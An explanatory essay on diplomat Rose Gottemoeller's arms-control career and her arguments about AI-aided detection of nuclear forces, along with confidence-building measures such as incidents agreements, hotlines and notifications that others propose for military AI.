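# Rose Gottemoeller on confidence-building measures and verification for military AI

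## Gottemoeller's arms control work and the tools she draws on

Rose Gottemoeller is an American diplomat who specializes in nuclear arms control. She led the US side in negotiating New START, the 2010 treaty that limited the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and Russia, and later served as deputy secretary general of NATO. Since 2021 she has also written, usually briefly, about how AI may affect the nuclear balance and how negotiators might respond.

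Those remarks belong to a wider debate about military AI, meaning AI used in weapons, targeting, intelligence analysis, warning or command. Rival states want to know each other's capabilities and intentions but would rather not reveal their own. Over some fifty years, Washington and Moscow worked out agreements that let each learn a good deal about the other's nuclear forces, but it isn't obvious that similar agreements would work for software.

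### Career

Gottemoeller entered the nuclear weapons field through her study of Russian. In Stanford University's interview *Rose Gottemoeller*, she calls herself a "Sputnik baby" because the Soviet satellite worried the US government into funding Russian classes in American high schools, and she signed up. She majored in Russian at Georgetown and thought of becoming a UN interpreter, then decided she would rather make policy. The RAND Corporation, a defence research institute, hired her to search Soviet military journals for a book on the first US-Soviet strategic arms agreement.

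In *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control Negotiations*, Gottemoeller recalls working on START in 1990 and 1991 "as a lowly State Department representative". START was the first treaty to reduce the two countries' strategic weapons. Stanford University's biography of her lists her later posts. She directed the Carnegie Moscow Center, a think tank, from 2006 to 2008. She negotiated New START in 2009 and 2010 as assistant secretary of state for arms control, verification and compliance, then spent nearly five years as under secretary for arms control and international security. She was at NATO from 2016 to 2019.

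At the State Department, she also learned how treaties fail. In *Testimony before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on an "Arms Race 2.0"*, Gottemoeller (2025) says she oversaw the department's reports on treaty compliance for nearly eight years. Between 2013 and 2016, she raised Russia's 9M729 missile with her Russian counterparts more than twenty times because it violated the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. They never acknowledged that the missile existed. She later wrote that the first Trump administration had good reason to leave the treaty in 2019.

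In 2022 and 2023 Gottemoeller sat on the Strategic Posture Commission, a bipartisan group that Congress set up to review US nuclear strategy. The commission concluded that the United States would for the first time face two nuclear peers, China and Russia, and would need a nuclear force "either larger in size, different in composition, or both". Gottemoeller approved the report, though she also argues for treaties. At Stanford she created a graduate course on verifying arms control treaties, and she takes part in unofficial talks with retired officials, scientists and academics from Russia, China and India.

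### Limits, confidence-building and verification

It helps to distinguish between limits on weapons, confidence-building measures and verification, which writers on arms control often conflate. Two states can agree on limits without arranging inspections, and they can build confidence without giving up any weapons.

A limit caps or bans something. The INF Treaty, for instance, banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres.

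A confidence-building measure makes a rival's military behaviour easier to predict, or misunderstandings easier to clear up, usually without limiting weapons. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other of ballistic missile launches. Each could still test as many missiles as before, but a notified test was less likely to look like an attack. Rules of conduct, such as the 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement on how ships and aircraft should behave when they meet, are also confidence-building measures.

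Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a state is keeping an agreement. The agreement may set limits or establish confidence-building measures, such as notices of missile launches, which the receiving state can compare with what its own early-warning sensors detect. Some evidence comes from national technical means, the satellites and other sensors a state uses to check another's compliance from outside its territory. The United States used them to discover Russia's tests of the 9M729 missile.

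Other evidence requires the inspected state's help, and collecting it is called cooperative verification. The best-known form is the on-site inspection. New START also required the two sides to exchange data twice a year on the numbers, types and locations of their weapons, and to notify each other of specified events, such as the movement of a missile. These notifications came almost daily. Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, count more than 25,000 under the treaty. In 2022, the United States sent 1,182 and received 891.

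The notifications travelled through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, permanently staffed offices in Washington and Moscow that the two governments agreed to set up in 1987. The centers also carry the launch notices required by the 1988 agreement. A notification can therefore serve either purpose. A launch notice prevents a misunderstanding, while a report that a missile has moved helps the other side check a declared total. This probably explains some of the confusion between the terms.

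Negotiators have also chosen what to limit based partly on what they could verify. Gottemoeller explains that strategic treaties have concentrated on missiles, bombers and launchers because national technical means can easily detect them and count them as they are destroyed. Treaties have not limited warheads in storage because neither government has so far let foreign inspectors into its sensitive warhead facilities.

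### New START from signature to expiry

New START set three ceilings for each country. Gottemoeller (2025), in *Getting the Most Out of New START Before It Expires*, gives them as follows:

- 700 deployed delivery vehicles, meaning intercontinental ballistic missiles, submarine-launched ballistic missiles and heavy bombers assigned to nuclear missions;
- 800 launchers for those missiles, deployed and non-deployed, with the bombers counted in the same total;
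- 1,550 deployed warheads.

The treaty entered into force in 2011 for ten years, with an option to extend it once for five more. Presidents Biden and Putin used this option in January 2021, according to a timeline from the Belfer Center (2026), a research centre at Harvard. Inspections had already stopped because of the COVID-19 pandemic. Technical teams were due to meet in the autumn of 2022 to plan how to resume them, but Putin ordered contact to cease. In February 2023 he suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, citing US support for Ukraine. Russia stopped sending data and notifications and refused inspections, and the United States eventually stopped implementing the treaty in response.

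The launch notices continued. Gottemoeller and Zhukov found in October 2023 that both governments were still committed to the 1988 agreement and that technicians were still testing the line several times a day. A modest confidence-building measure had outlasted the main treaty's elaborate verification system. This is only one case, but it suggests that a measure that requires little of either side can survive a political rupture that stops inspections.

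For its last three years, New START had ceilings that the United States could check only through national technical means. Gottemoeller (2026), in *Strategic competition in an unconstrained, Post-New START Treaty environment*, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the treaty had nevertheless kept Russian forces within its limits, and that US satellites and other sensors had confirmed this. A footnote to her December testimony quotes a more cautious assessment from the US government's 2024 compliance report. The government had high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the ceilings but thought it "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number" for parts of the year. That much doubt is about what one would expect without inspections, because satellites are good at finding launchers but much worse at showing how many warheads each missile carries.

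On 22 September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the ceilings for one year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. Trump told reporters that it sounded like a good idea, but no formal US reply followed. Gottemoeller supported the offer but also wanted both sides to restart data exchanges, notifications and inspections while the treaty was still in force, so that each would have up-to-date information on the other's forces when it expired.

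New START expired on 5 February 2026. Gottemoeller (2026), in *New START ends. But a one-year extension could bring many benefits*, writes that Trump said again that day that he wanted a better treaty, while Russia's foreign minister said Russia would keep to New START's limits for a year if the United States did the same. The expiry also ended a legal promise not to interfere with each other's national technical means, which the two countries had maintained in one agreement or another since 1972. Gottemoeller had told senators in December that she was worried about losing it.

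### Predictability and the case for restraint

Gottemoeller's main argument for treaties is that they make a rival's forces predictable. Under a ceiling, planners know roughly how many weapons they will face, and verification lets them check whether the ceiling is holding. They can then prepare for a known number instead of the worst case. She values the resulting savings as much as the stability. Gottemoeller (2020), in *Rethinking Nuclear Arms Control*, argues that a country that overspends on nuclear weapons will underspend on conventional forces, intelligence and communications, and says, "Budget and opportunity costs are at the heart of the rationale."

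For example, Gottemoeller supported Putin's offer to keep the old ceilings for a year. Russia has spare production capacity and missiles that can carry more warheads than they now do, so without a ceiling it could add warheads quickly. The United States would have to plan for that and for China's build-up at the same time. The extra year would postpone the Russian part of the problem, and in her view it would not disadvantage the United States, because preparations to add American warheads could go ahead meanwhile.

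Gottemoeller describes deterrence and arms control as symbiotic. She told the Foreign Relations Committee that diplomacy "should never be conducted for its own sake" and had to be accompanied by modernising US missiles, submarines and bombers. Negotiations also let a government tell a rival directly that it has noticed a violation, which she considers a form of deterrence.

The idea that predictability makes anyone safer is a reasonable bet backed by a few episodes, and Gottemoeller and Zhukov present it as one. Deployed warheads fell from about 12,000 on each side to 1,550 in roughly thirty years, but Gottemoeller acknowledges that unilateral decisions in Washington and Moscow accounted for the vast elimination of warheads that accompanied the treaties. She and Zhukov also concede that there is little public evidence that the risk reduction centers prevented accidental escalation, and that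 the link between openness and security "is not axiomatic".

Her views on nuclear spending have changed. In December 2025 she called completing the nuclear modernisation programme the top priority. Six months later, in the *Foreign Affairs* essay *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), she wrote that heavy investment of this kind by the United States, Russia and China "may not be worthwhile", and that defences and resilience might be better value. Her main example was Ukraine's use of cheap drones in June 2025 to destroy Russian strategic bombers on their airfields.

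Gottemoeller's position on new military technology has been steadier. In *The Case Against a New Arms Race*, written after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, she advises Washington to modernise its nuclear forces as planned and put its main emphasis on developing new technologies for military use. She argues that nuclear restraint frees attention and money for technologies such as advanced sensors and drone swarms. She does not want AI held back in the way she wants warheads held back.

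### What she has said about AI

Her direct statements on AI are few, and most are short. Interviews and talks on the subject are harder still to find; the recent recordings that Stanford lists are about New START and arms control with Russia. In order of date, the main texts are these:

- While she was assistant secretary of state, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Arms Control in the Information Age* reported a speech in which she said that technology and new media had changed how states negotiate and carry out arms control agreements. The subject was information technology in general.
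- In October 2021 came her fullest treatment. Gottemoeller (2021), in *The Standstill Conundrum*, argues that sensors and AI-driven analysis may expose second-strike forces, the submarines and mobile missiles meant to survive an attack and retaliate. One sentence near the end concerns software: the hardware limits of traditional treaties will not be enough to deal with "the dominance of software in new technologies". She doesn't say what a limit on software would look like.
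- In October 2023 the paper with Zhukov gave AI a single phrase. It names disinformation "fueled by generative artificial intelligence" among the things that make accidental conflict more likely.
- In December 2025 *Getting the Most Out of New START Before It Expires* devoted a paragraph to AI, and this is her most concrete diplomatic proposal on it. Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, had agreed in Lima in November 2024 that a human should always be in the loop in decisions on nuclear command and control. Gottemoeller points out that nobody had settled what that meant. She wants the United States and China to work it out, then bring in Russia, Britain and France.
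- On 10 December 2025 her Senate testimony listed things that Trump and Xi might agree at a summit, among them a US-Chinese risk reduction center and a ban on certain orbital weapons. AI is not on the list, although the article that proposed the human-in-the-loop talks dates from the same month.
- In February 2026 she told the Armed Services Committee that "new technologies" might disrupt or sustain nuclear stability and that no one yet understood which. She called this a vital topic for talks with adversaries and did not name AI.
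- In June 2026 *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* gave it part of one sentence: AI is transforming decision-making in war and may raise the risk of accidental escalation.

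## Her argument about AI-aided detection of nuclear forces

In *The Standstill Conundrum*, Gottemoeller treats AI as a tool for sorting through the sensor data that could expose second-strike forces. She is writing about nuclear stability, a much narrower subject than how to regulate military AI in general, and autonomous weapons appear only in passing. Her reasoning runs as follows:

1. A state can be sure of retaliating only if some of its weapons survive a first strike. Submarines and mobile missiles survive because the attacker doesn't know where they are.
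2. Large networks of sensors, with AI to analyse what they collect, will make those weapons possible to find.
3. The nuclear powers are competing for the same technology and will get it at about the same time, 20 to 25 years after 2021.
4. They will therefore all become vulnerable together, and so will share a reason to negotiate.

Gottemoeller credits earlier writers with the point that nuclear forces are becoming harder to hide. She believes her new contribution is the claim that all the major nuclear powers will lose the ability to hide them at around the same time, leaving them in what she calls "transparency parity". Much of her optimism depends on that claim, and recent work gives reason to doubt it.

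### What concealment provides

The United States and Russia keep land-based missiles on high alert so that either could launch them during an attack. Gottemoeller describes submarines as an additional insurance policy, since they could retaliate even if a surprise attack destroyed everything on land. Russia and China rely more on mobile missiles for this purpose, which can hide in forests and are easier to communicate with than submerged submarines.

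How much a country would lose if its hidden nuclear weapons could be found depends on what other weapons it has. Britain and France rely on small submarine forces, which are big enough to get through Moscow's missile defences but much smaller than Russia's arsenal. A country with hundreds of missiles in silos would still have something to launch, but its leaders would have to decide within minutes, before the silos were hit, whereas hidden weapons let a government wait and find out what has happened.

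### Finding mobile missiles

Gottemoeller's argument about land-based forces was already fairly strong in 2021. Commercial satellites were passing over the same spot several times a day, with sensors that work in darkness and through cloud, and AI could pick out changes faster than human analysts. She expected Russian and Chinese mobile missiles to become unable to hide "in the foreseeable future".

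She is much less sure that anyone could destroy them. She writes that hitting many moving launchers at once would be "extraordinarily difficult, some would say impossible". Defenders could use new technology to improve their concealment and decoys, and she calls it far-fetched that an attacker could get scattered weapons to fire in one perfectly timed strike. Horowitz (2026) similarly objects in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that the launcher will have moved by the time tracking data has reached a weapon and the weapon has reached its target.

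That objection is weaker if the attacker is willing to use nuclear weapons. In a 2026 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace explained that most unclassified models have the attacker bombard the whole area where a launcher might be. The size of that area depends on how far the launcher could have driven since the attacker last saw it. A launcher that can travel at 60 kilometres an hour in any direction could be anywhere in a circle of about 2,800 square kilometres after 30 minutes, roughly the flight time of a land-based missile between Russia and the United States. After 10 minutes, the circle is only about 310 square kilometres. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) gives 10 minutes as the time a submarine-launched missile on a low trajectory would need to cover 2,000 kilometres. Faster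 missiles and more recent tracking data therefore greatly reduce the area the attacker must bombard, and AI can supply that data.

The same geometry helps the defender, because a launcher that drives twice as fast has four times the area to hide in. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official who was also on the podcast, listed other cheap countermeasures, such as netting over roads and decoy vehicles. Each convincing decoy gives the attacker another target to track and perhaps use warheads on. She also asked whether a president would trust an AI system that gave the location of every Chinese nuclear weapon with complete certainty. The system probably couldn't be tested in advance, and a small error could lead to the destruction of several cities.

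### Finding submarines

Gottemoeller had long doubted that anyone could make the oceans transparent. Quantum sensing, which uses quantum effects to make very sensitive measurements, led her to wonder whether it might happen within 20 or 25 years.

Most of the recent work that challenges her argument is about physics. Seawater blocks radar almost completely, so navies depend on sound, and modern submarines are very quiet. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that they sometimes collide because neither crew has detected the other. AI might help by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellite radar, which can sometimes pick up a submarine's wake. But a defender can play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker as a decoy, and an attacker that misses one submarine may miss as many as 200 warheads. Winter-Levy cited a study in which Tom Stefanick concluded that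 missile submarines will probably remain reliable for the next 20 years and beyond. That covers most or all of the period in which Gottemoeller expects them to become vulnerable.

Underwater drones could in principle follow a submarine once something else had found it. Horowitz doubts that they will do this reliably, because they are small, have little power and can't easily communicate. Monitoring even British and Chinese submarines, which have to pass through known chokepoints, would take an enormous number of sensors. O'Connor reports in *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk* (2026) that the US Navy's largest drone project, the Orca, is about five years late. Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026) describes the seas as "far from transparent" for now.

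Pimpale is more confident that detection will work. He proposes a dense constellation of radar satellites to look for submarines' wakes. Other satellites would carry lidar, a laser sensor that he says can detect a stationary submarine down to 200 metres. But the wakes are visible only in some conditions, and lidar needs clear weather. He accepts that satellites would reveal positions only temporarily and that continuous tracking would need drones, which he expects AI research to improve.

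These disagreements are partly about what AI will do. In Gottemoeller's essay it analyses data, and no amount of analysis will recover a signal that the sensors never picked up. AI that speeds up the invention of better sensors would be a bigger threat. In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security* (2026), Pruet, Makanju and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI is speeding up progress in undersea sensing tenfold. A decade of research would then produce a century's worth of advances, well within the working lives of the submarines the United States is now building. They offer this as an illustration and decline to predict a date. The arguments from physics are good evidence about today's sensors and their likely successors, but they can't settle what would happen if research became that much faster.

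### Whether rivals become vulnerable together

Gottemoeller expects parity because every nuclear power will work hard to keep up. She accepts that the transition will be uneven and may bring "risky asymmetries". A state that was ahead might believe it could disarm its rival. The rival might fear a disarming strike and put its forces on hair-trigger alert, even if the leading state did not intend to attack.

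Her own evidence suggests that the unevenness could last a long time. Satellites were already exposing Russian and Chinese mobile missiles in 2021, while the threat to American submarines depended on a technology only starting to leave the laboratory. Geography matters as well. Winter-Levy points out that at times between the 1960s and the 1980s the US Navy was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines. They were noisier than American ones and had to pass through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. American submarines had direct access to two oceans, an advantage that equal technology would not have removed.

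Pimpale thinks AI could widen such gaps. He argues that deterrence has held largely because disarming a nuclear power costs far more than adding missiles to its arsenal. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, which favours the attacker. If a country with a large lead in AI could build interceptors for $100,000, the advantage would shift to the defender. He expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware by a factor of ten by the mid-2030s, but that would only bring the interceptor down to the price of the missile. Reaching $100,000 would take a hundredfold cut. Countermeasures such as netting and decoys, which are cheap even without AI, could also offset the advantage he describes.

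Parity could fail even if Pimpale is wrong about interceptors. Pruet and colleagues consider a future in which militarily important AI needs far more computing than anyone has yet paid for. Only the United States and perhaps China could then afford it, and the other nuclear powers would keep falling further behind. Gottemoeller's advice that the United States must not let itself be outpaced doesn't help, because every rival will presumably reach the same conclusion about itself. That might keep them level, but each would have good reason to try to get ahead.

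### Whether equal vulnerability would be stable

Gottemoeller sees reason for hope even if parity arrives, because more missiles would then bring no advantage. Rivals could find and target each new one as soon as it was deployed. She puts this cautiously, writing that "one might argue" that mutual vulnerability could be stabilising.

This is a decent argument about arms races, but it doesn't show that anyone would hold fire in a crisis. During the Cold War both sides had vulnerable cities and weapons that could survive an attack, so neither could escape retaliation by striking first. In the standstill the weapons are vulnerable too, so striking first could give a country an advantage even if the two forces are equal. Suppose two countries each have 100 missiles with four warheads apiece, and it takes two warheads to destroy a missile. If one country knows where all the other's missiles are,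 it can fire 50 of its own, destroy all 100 and have 50 left.

Gottemoeller recognises the problem, writing that submarines and mobile missiles would come under the same "use-or-lose" pressure as missiles in silos, and that all of them would have to stand on high alert. The *Introduction* to a 2026 *Texas National Security Review* roundtable on emerging technologies lists other ways states might react, including launching on warning of an attack, before any warhead had landed, and authorising field commanders to fire without further orders. Both make a false alarm more dangerous. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported an American attack that wasn't happening, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it to be a malfunction.

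Horowitz expects states to take more risks with AI in their nuclear systems when they are less confident that they could retaliate. A government that feared for its submarines might therefore automate its warning system to save time, and lose some of the human judgement that mattered in 1983. Equal vulnerability looks more like a shared danger than a source of stability. It could still give rivals a reason to negotiate, which is the strongest part of Gottemoeller's argument.

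### A pledge not to target, and limits on technology

Gottemoeller suggests three things that nuclear states might negotiate:

- a promise not to target one another's second-strike forces, which she calls "sanctuary";
- measures to make those forces more predictable, such as exchanges of information;
- limits or controls on technologies and weapons.

There is some precedent for rivals agreeing to protect each other's ability to retaliate. A Carnegie Endowment paper describes how George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed on a definition of strategic stability in June 1990, near the end of the START negotiations. Their definition meant removing incentives to strike first. Neither side's defences should undermine the other's ability to retaliate, and each missile should carry fewer warheads. In the example above, single-warhead missiles would remove the advantage of shooting first, because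 the attacker would have to use two missiles to destroy one.

The sanctuary pledge would be a statement of policy that Gottemoeller wants to provide a "normative underpinning" for other restraints. She doesn't claim that it would be enough alone. The pledge would be very hard to check, because war plans are secret and a government could change them without moving any weapons. A promise not to target submarines also wouldn't necessarily stop anyone from tracking them.

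It's also unclear which weapons the pledge would cover. Gottemoeller notes that American submarine missiles and Russian mobile missiles are accurate enough to use in a first strike. A state that promised not to target them would be protecting weapons that could be used to attack it. Keeping foreign sensors and attack submarines out of agreed patrol areas could make the promise more concrete, though she doesn't propose this. This arrangement would suit Russia and China, whose submarines generally stay close to home, much better than the United States, whose submarines depend on whole oceans to hide in.

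She hopes that verifiable limits could make the pledge more believable, but doesn't name a technology to limit. She also admits that "the history of technology control is not encouraging", and refers readers to a book on missiles with multiple warheads. Starting with satellites would be awkward because commercial companies own many of them and governments use the same kinds of images to check treaties. Gottemoeller also wanted to keep limits on nuclear weapons themselves, so that no state could suddenly expand its arsenal. New START, the last treaty to set such limits for the United States and Russia, has expired.

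Pimpale names possible targets: satellite constellations, missile interceptors and the computing power used for military research. He doubts that such a treaty would happen, because the leading country has "no incentive" to give up its advantage. If he is right, limits of this kind depend on the parity that Gottemoeller predicts. But he overstates the point. He also warns that a country falling behind might sabotage its rival's AI projects or even attack its data centres. Pruet and colleagues likewise argue that the weaker side has more reason to attack early if AI is about to give its rival a sudden, decisive advantage. A leader that took this seriously might accept some limits to avoid a war. It would probably be easier to persuade before anyone knew who would win the race.

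## Hotlines, notifications and rules of conduct for military AI

Gottemoeller's ideas for making nuclear forces more predictable would require less of governments than limits on technology would. In *The Standstill Conundrum*, she suggests exchanges of information and better secure links for real-time talks between leaders. She also wants Washington to ask to observe Russian and Chinese exercises, and to talk to both countries at every level, from summits and military staff talks to unofficial expert meetings.

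In December 2025, Gottemoeller suggested to senators that the US and China set up a Nuclear Risk Reduction Center to handle routine messages about nuclear risks. China has long refused two-way nuclear talks, but she gave three reasons why Xi might now agree. He had just agreed to summits with Trump in 2026. In a new white paper, China had shown some willingness to explore nuclear "transparency", though she said its full meaning wasn't yet known. And Chinese participants in unofficial talks had begun to explain why their country was modernising its nuclear forces.

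She doesn't present any of these as a way to manage military AI. Her one diplomatic proposal on AI itself is for the talks about keeping a human in the loop. Other people have done most of the work of adapting Cold War tools to AI. One example is Christina Knight and Scott Singer's *Foreign Affairs* essay *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026). The Hoover Institution, where Gottemoeller is a fellow, lists the essay on its website, but she did not co-write it.

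### Rules of conduct

The usual model is the Incidents at Sea agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed on 25 May 1972. Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, describes the years of harassment that led to it, in which aircraft flew low over ships and ships deliberately bumped each other. Soviet warships collided with an American destroyer that was trying to stop them from disrupting a carrier's flight operations. On 25 May 1968, a Soviet bomber made several close passes of another carrier and then crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing its whole crew.

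The agreement told crews to stay out of each other's formations, use standard signals and keep surveillance ships at a safe distance. They were not to simulate attacks on the other side's ships or shine spotlights on their bridges. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the negotiators settled on general descriptions of good conduct instead of fixed distances. A 1973 protocol added a promise not to simulate attacks on civilian ships. The two navies also agreed to meet every year to review the rules, and they were still meeting in May 2021, when the U.S. Navy reported a meeting in Moscow.

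The Federation of American Scientists notes that the agreement does not directly affect the size, weaponry or structure of either side's forces. Either navy could have doubled its fleet without breaking it. The agreement therefore did not require counting weapons, which is a large part of its appeal for AI, where nobody has found an obvious equivalent of the missile or launcher to count.

Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an AI version in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Their "international autonomous incidents agreement" would set rules for how autonomous aircraft and vessels behave around other countries' forces. Governments could also share information about planned deployments in disputed areas and consult each other when something went wrong. The agreement wouldn't have to be legally binding,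 but Horowitz and Scharre think it would probably need to be in writing so everyone knew what to expect.

Horowitz and Scharre's best argument is that outsiders can see what a drone does even though they can't read its code. A foreign navy can tell whether an uncrewed boat has kept its distance, just as an American captain in 1972 could see a Soviet ship cutting across his bow without knowing its orders. They also cite maritime prize law, the old rules on which ships a captain could attack or seize in wartime. Captains once operated largely beyond the reach of their governments, so rules agreed in advance had to guide some decisions that orders could not.

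They are less sure about two additions. Countries could mark their craft with paint, lights or radio signals to show how autonomous they are, but these markings would be easy to fake or misunderstand. Countries could also keep autonomous systems out of certain areas. This would help most in disputed waters, where governments are least likely to accept it because staying away might look like giving up a claim.

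Tom Shugart turned these ideas into a negotiating plan for the United States and China in another CNAS report, *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024). The United States and its allies would first declare rules for their own uncrewed craft. The United States and China would then make small changes to their existing maritime agreements before trying for a more ambitious version, which would include radio frequencies on which crewed ships could contact uncrewed ones and a ban on blinding a drone's navigation sensors. Neither country would put nuclear weapons on uncrewed craft.

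Shugart builds on collision regulations and other existing rules because both governments already accept them. This approach has drawn some Chinese interest. Horowitz and Scharre point to a February 2020 article in which Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese military, called for US-Chinese confidence-building measures on military AI and cited the 1972 agreement as an example.

### The Black Sea collision

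On 14 March 2023, a Russian fighter harassed an American MQ-9 Reaper drone over the Black Sea. The pilot dumped fuel, flew in front of the drone and eventually struck it, and it crashed in international waters. According to War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident* (2024), this would have violated the 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement only if the American aircraft had had a crew.

The gap would be easy to close on paper. The US-Soviet *Agreement on the Prevention of Dangerous Military Activities*, signed in 1989 and published by the United Nations the following year, has a definition of aircraft that covers any military aircraft and doesn't require a crew. Governments can also revise old rules. A 2021 protocol published by the UK government rewrote parts of Britain's incidents agreement with Russia and forbids ships from deliberately jamming the other side's communications. This ban matters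 more to a remotely piloted drone than to a crewed ship, because jamming can cut the drone off from its operator.

But Shugart doubts that better rules would have saved the Reaper. Confidence-building measures help governments that want to avoid an accident, but they can't stop a government that has decided to interfere. A rule covering drones would probably have been most useful afterwards, by giving the United States a clear violation to complain about.

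Shugart describes drones as a possible "half-rung" on the ladder of escalation. A country can presumably show resolve by attacking one without killing anybody, and the other side can choose to let it pass. Governments might not want a rule that removes this option by giving drones the same protection as crewed aircraft. After running a tabletop exercise on a hypothetical crisis, Shugart also warned that one or both sides might set the rules aside in a real one. His own plan would let either country suspend everything except the ban on nuclear weapons at any time. This makes the agreement easier to sign, but it's a serious weakness if the aim is to control a crisis that has already started.

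At least both governments knew that a Russian pilot was flying the fighter and that people on the ground were operating the Reaper. If software had been flying the fighter, Moscow could have blamed a malfunction, and Washington would have had no good way to tell whether that was true.

Horowitz and Scharre worry about this kind of ambiguity. They point out that a human officer can follow an instruction like "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", while an autonomous system may follow its programming even when its commander would want something else. Current AI models are much better at following loosely worded instructions than the systems they described in 2021. That makes the software less rigid, but it may also make it harder to predict, including for the country that deployed it.

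The simplest answer is to hold the state that deploys a craft responsible for whatever it does, whether the cause was an order, a design choice or a malfunction. Outsiders would still have to identify that state, and Shugart says they can't readily check which state controls an uncrewed craft or whether a company is running it for a government. Pedrozo raised a similar objection to an incidents agreement with China, arguing that it wouldn't apply to the law enforcement vessels, fishing trawlers and small cargo ships responsible for much of the harassment.

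Any such rules would be harder to maintain in war. Prize law broke down in the First World War because submarines couldn't follow it without surfacing, which exposed them to attack. Horowitz and Scharre use this as a warning about incentives to defect. A rule requiring drones to broadcast their positions could fail for the same reason, since broadcasting carries little risk in peacetime but would make drones easy targets in a war.

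### Hotlines

After the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct link between their leaders in 1963. It carried written messages, so each side had an exact text to translate and some time to think about its reply. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers later handled routine messages, which could then arrive without looking like a sign of crisis.

A hotline for military AI could connect the commands whose drones operate near each other. If one side's autonomous boat started behaving strangely, the other side could ask what it was doing before deciding whether to fire. Horowitz and Scharre also see value in private military talks before a deployment, because officers can ask questions and explain themselves without having to look tough in public.

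A hotline won't help much during a fight between machines. If two autonomous patrol boats exchange fire for ten seconds, the fight will be over before anyone has written a message. Horowitz and Scharre fear that small mistakes could grow into something catastrophic before people have time to intervene. Any protection against that has to be programmed into the machines beforehand. They suggest a "shoot-second posture", in which autonomous systems fire only if someone fires at them first. If every country did this, no system would start the shooting, provided its sensors were right. A boat that mistook a collision for an attack would fire even though nobody had fired at it.

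The hotline is still useful after the first ten seconds. Both governments then have minutes or hours to decide whether to send crewed ships and aircraft. If one says that it gave no order to attack and is recalling its other boats, the other has some reason to doubt that the attack was deliberate, and it can watch whether the boats turn round. American and Chinese specialists writing for Brookings distinguish between measures that make AI-driven military crises less likely and measures that limit the harm when one occurs. A hotline mostly belongs in the second group.

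These measures assume that the other side will answer. In 2024 Shugart wrote that China had often rebuffed American efforts to restore military links, and that it seemed to treat contact as a reward for less hostile behaviour. A hotline would then go unanswered when it was needed most. Messages that do get through may also be misread. In *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, Swaine (2026) describes a private crisis simulation in which the American team thought it was showing restraint while the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. The two sides needed to have discussed beforehand what particular military moves mean, and a faster connection wouldn't have solved that problem. This is a good argument for the regular contact that Gottemoeller wants.

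### Notifications and data exchanges

Notices of missile launches work well partly because a launch is easy to define and very hard to hide. The closest AI equivalent is a notice that autonomous craft will be operating in a certain area. It could give the dates and describe how the craft will react if another ship comes close. Foreign crews would be less likely to mistake ordinary behaviour for a threat, and they could check whether the craft kept to the stated area. But the notice might reveal an operation the sender wanted to keep quiet.

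Shugart recommends a different kind of notice, a way for uncrewed craft to signal that their operators have lost control. Ships already do something similar, showing two red lights at night when they can't manoeuvre properly. But the signal could also encourage a rival to pick up the drone, so navies may be reluctant to use it.

Failures inside a military network would be even harder to cover with notifications, because other countries might never see them and the government concerned would have to notice the problem and then admit it. Gottemoeller's proposed US-Chinese center could carry both kinds of message, since the US-Russian centers already handle notices under more than one agreement. That would extend her proposal, which was about nuclear risks.

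Data exchanges are the hardest of the four tools to adapt. AI has no equivalent of the weapons lists exchanged under New START, and it's doubtful whether anyone could check declarations about software. Horowitz and Scharre suggest that militaries could take the more modest step of publishing how they test AI systems before using them, without revealing what the systems can do. They want to prevent a race in which each country cuts back on testing because it thinks its rival has done so. Evidence that the rival still tests carefully would make it easier for a country to keep testing carefully too.

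A country that learns to test its AI better will have weapons that are less likely to cause an accident, but also more likely to work in a war. Horowitz and Scharre don't claim to know which effect matters more. Even with a full account of the tests, a rival won't know what a system will do in circumstances that nobody tested.

### What the United States and China have agreed

In November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Gottemoeller thinks negotiators still need to define what this means. The statement covered only nuclear use and did not set up a channel for messages.

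The idea of a channel came up again before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, when US officials proposed a dialogue through which the two governments would notify each other of national security incidents involving AI. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, quotes the accounts each government published after the summit. The White House said the two governments had agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, with the next exchange by November, and to create a communication channel for incidents. China's account, which was more general, said the two countries could continue their dialogue and that AI must stay under human control. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, note that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

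Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026), no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

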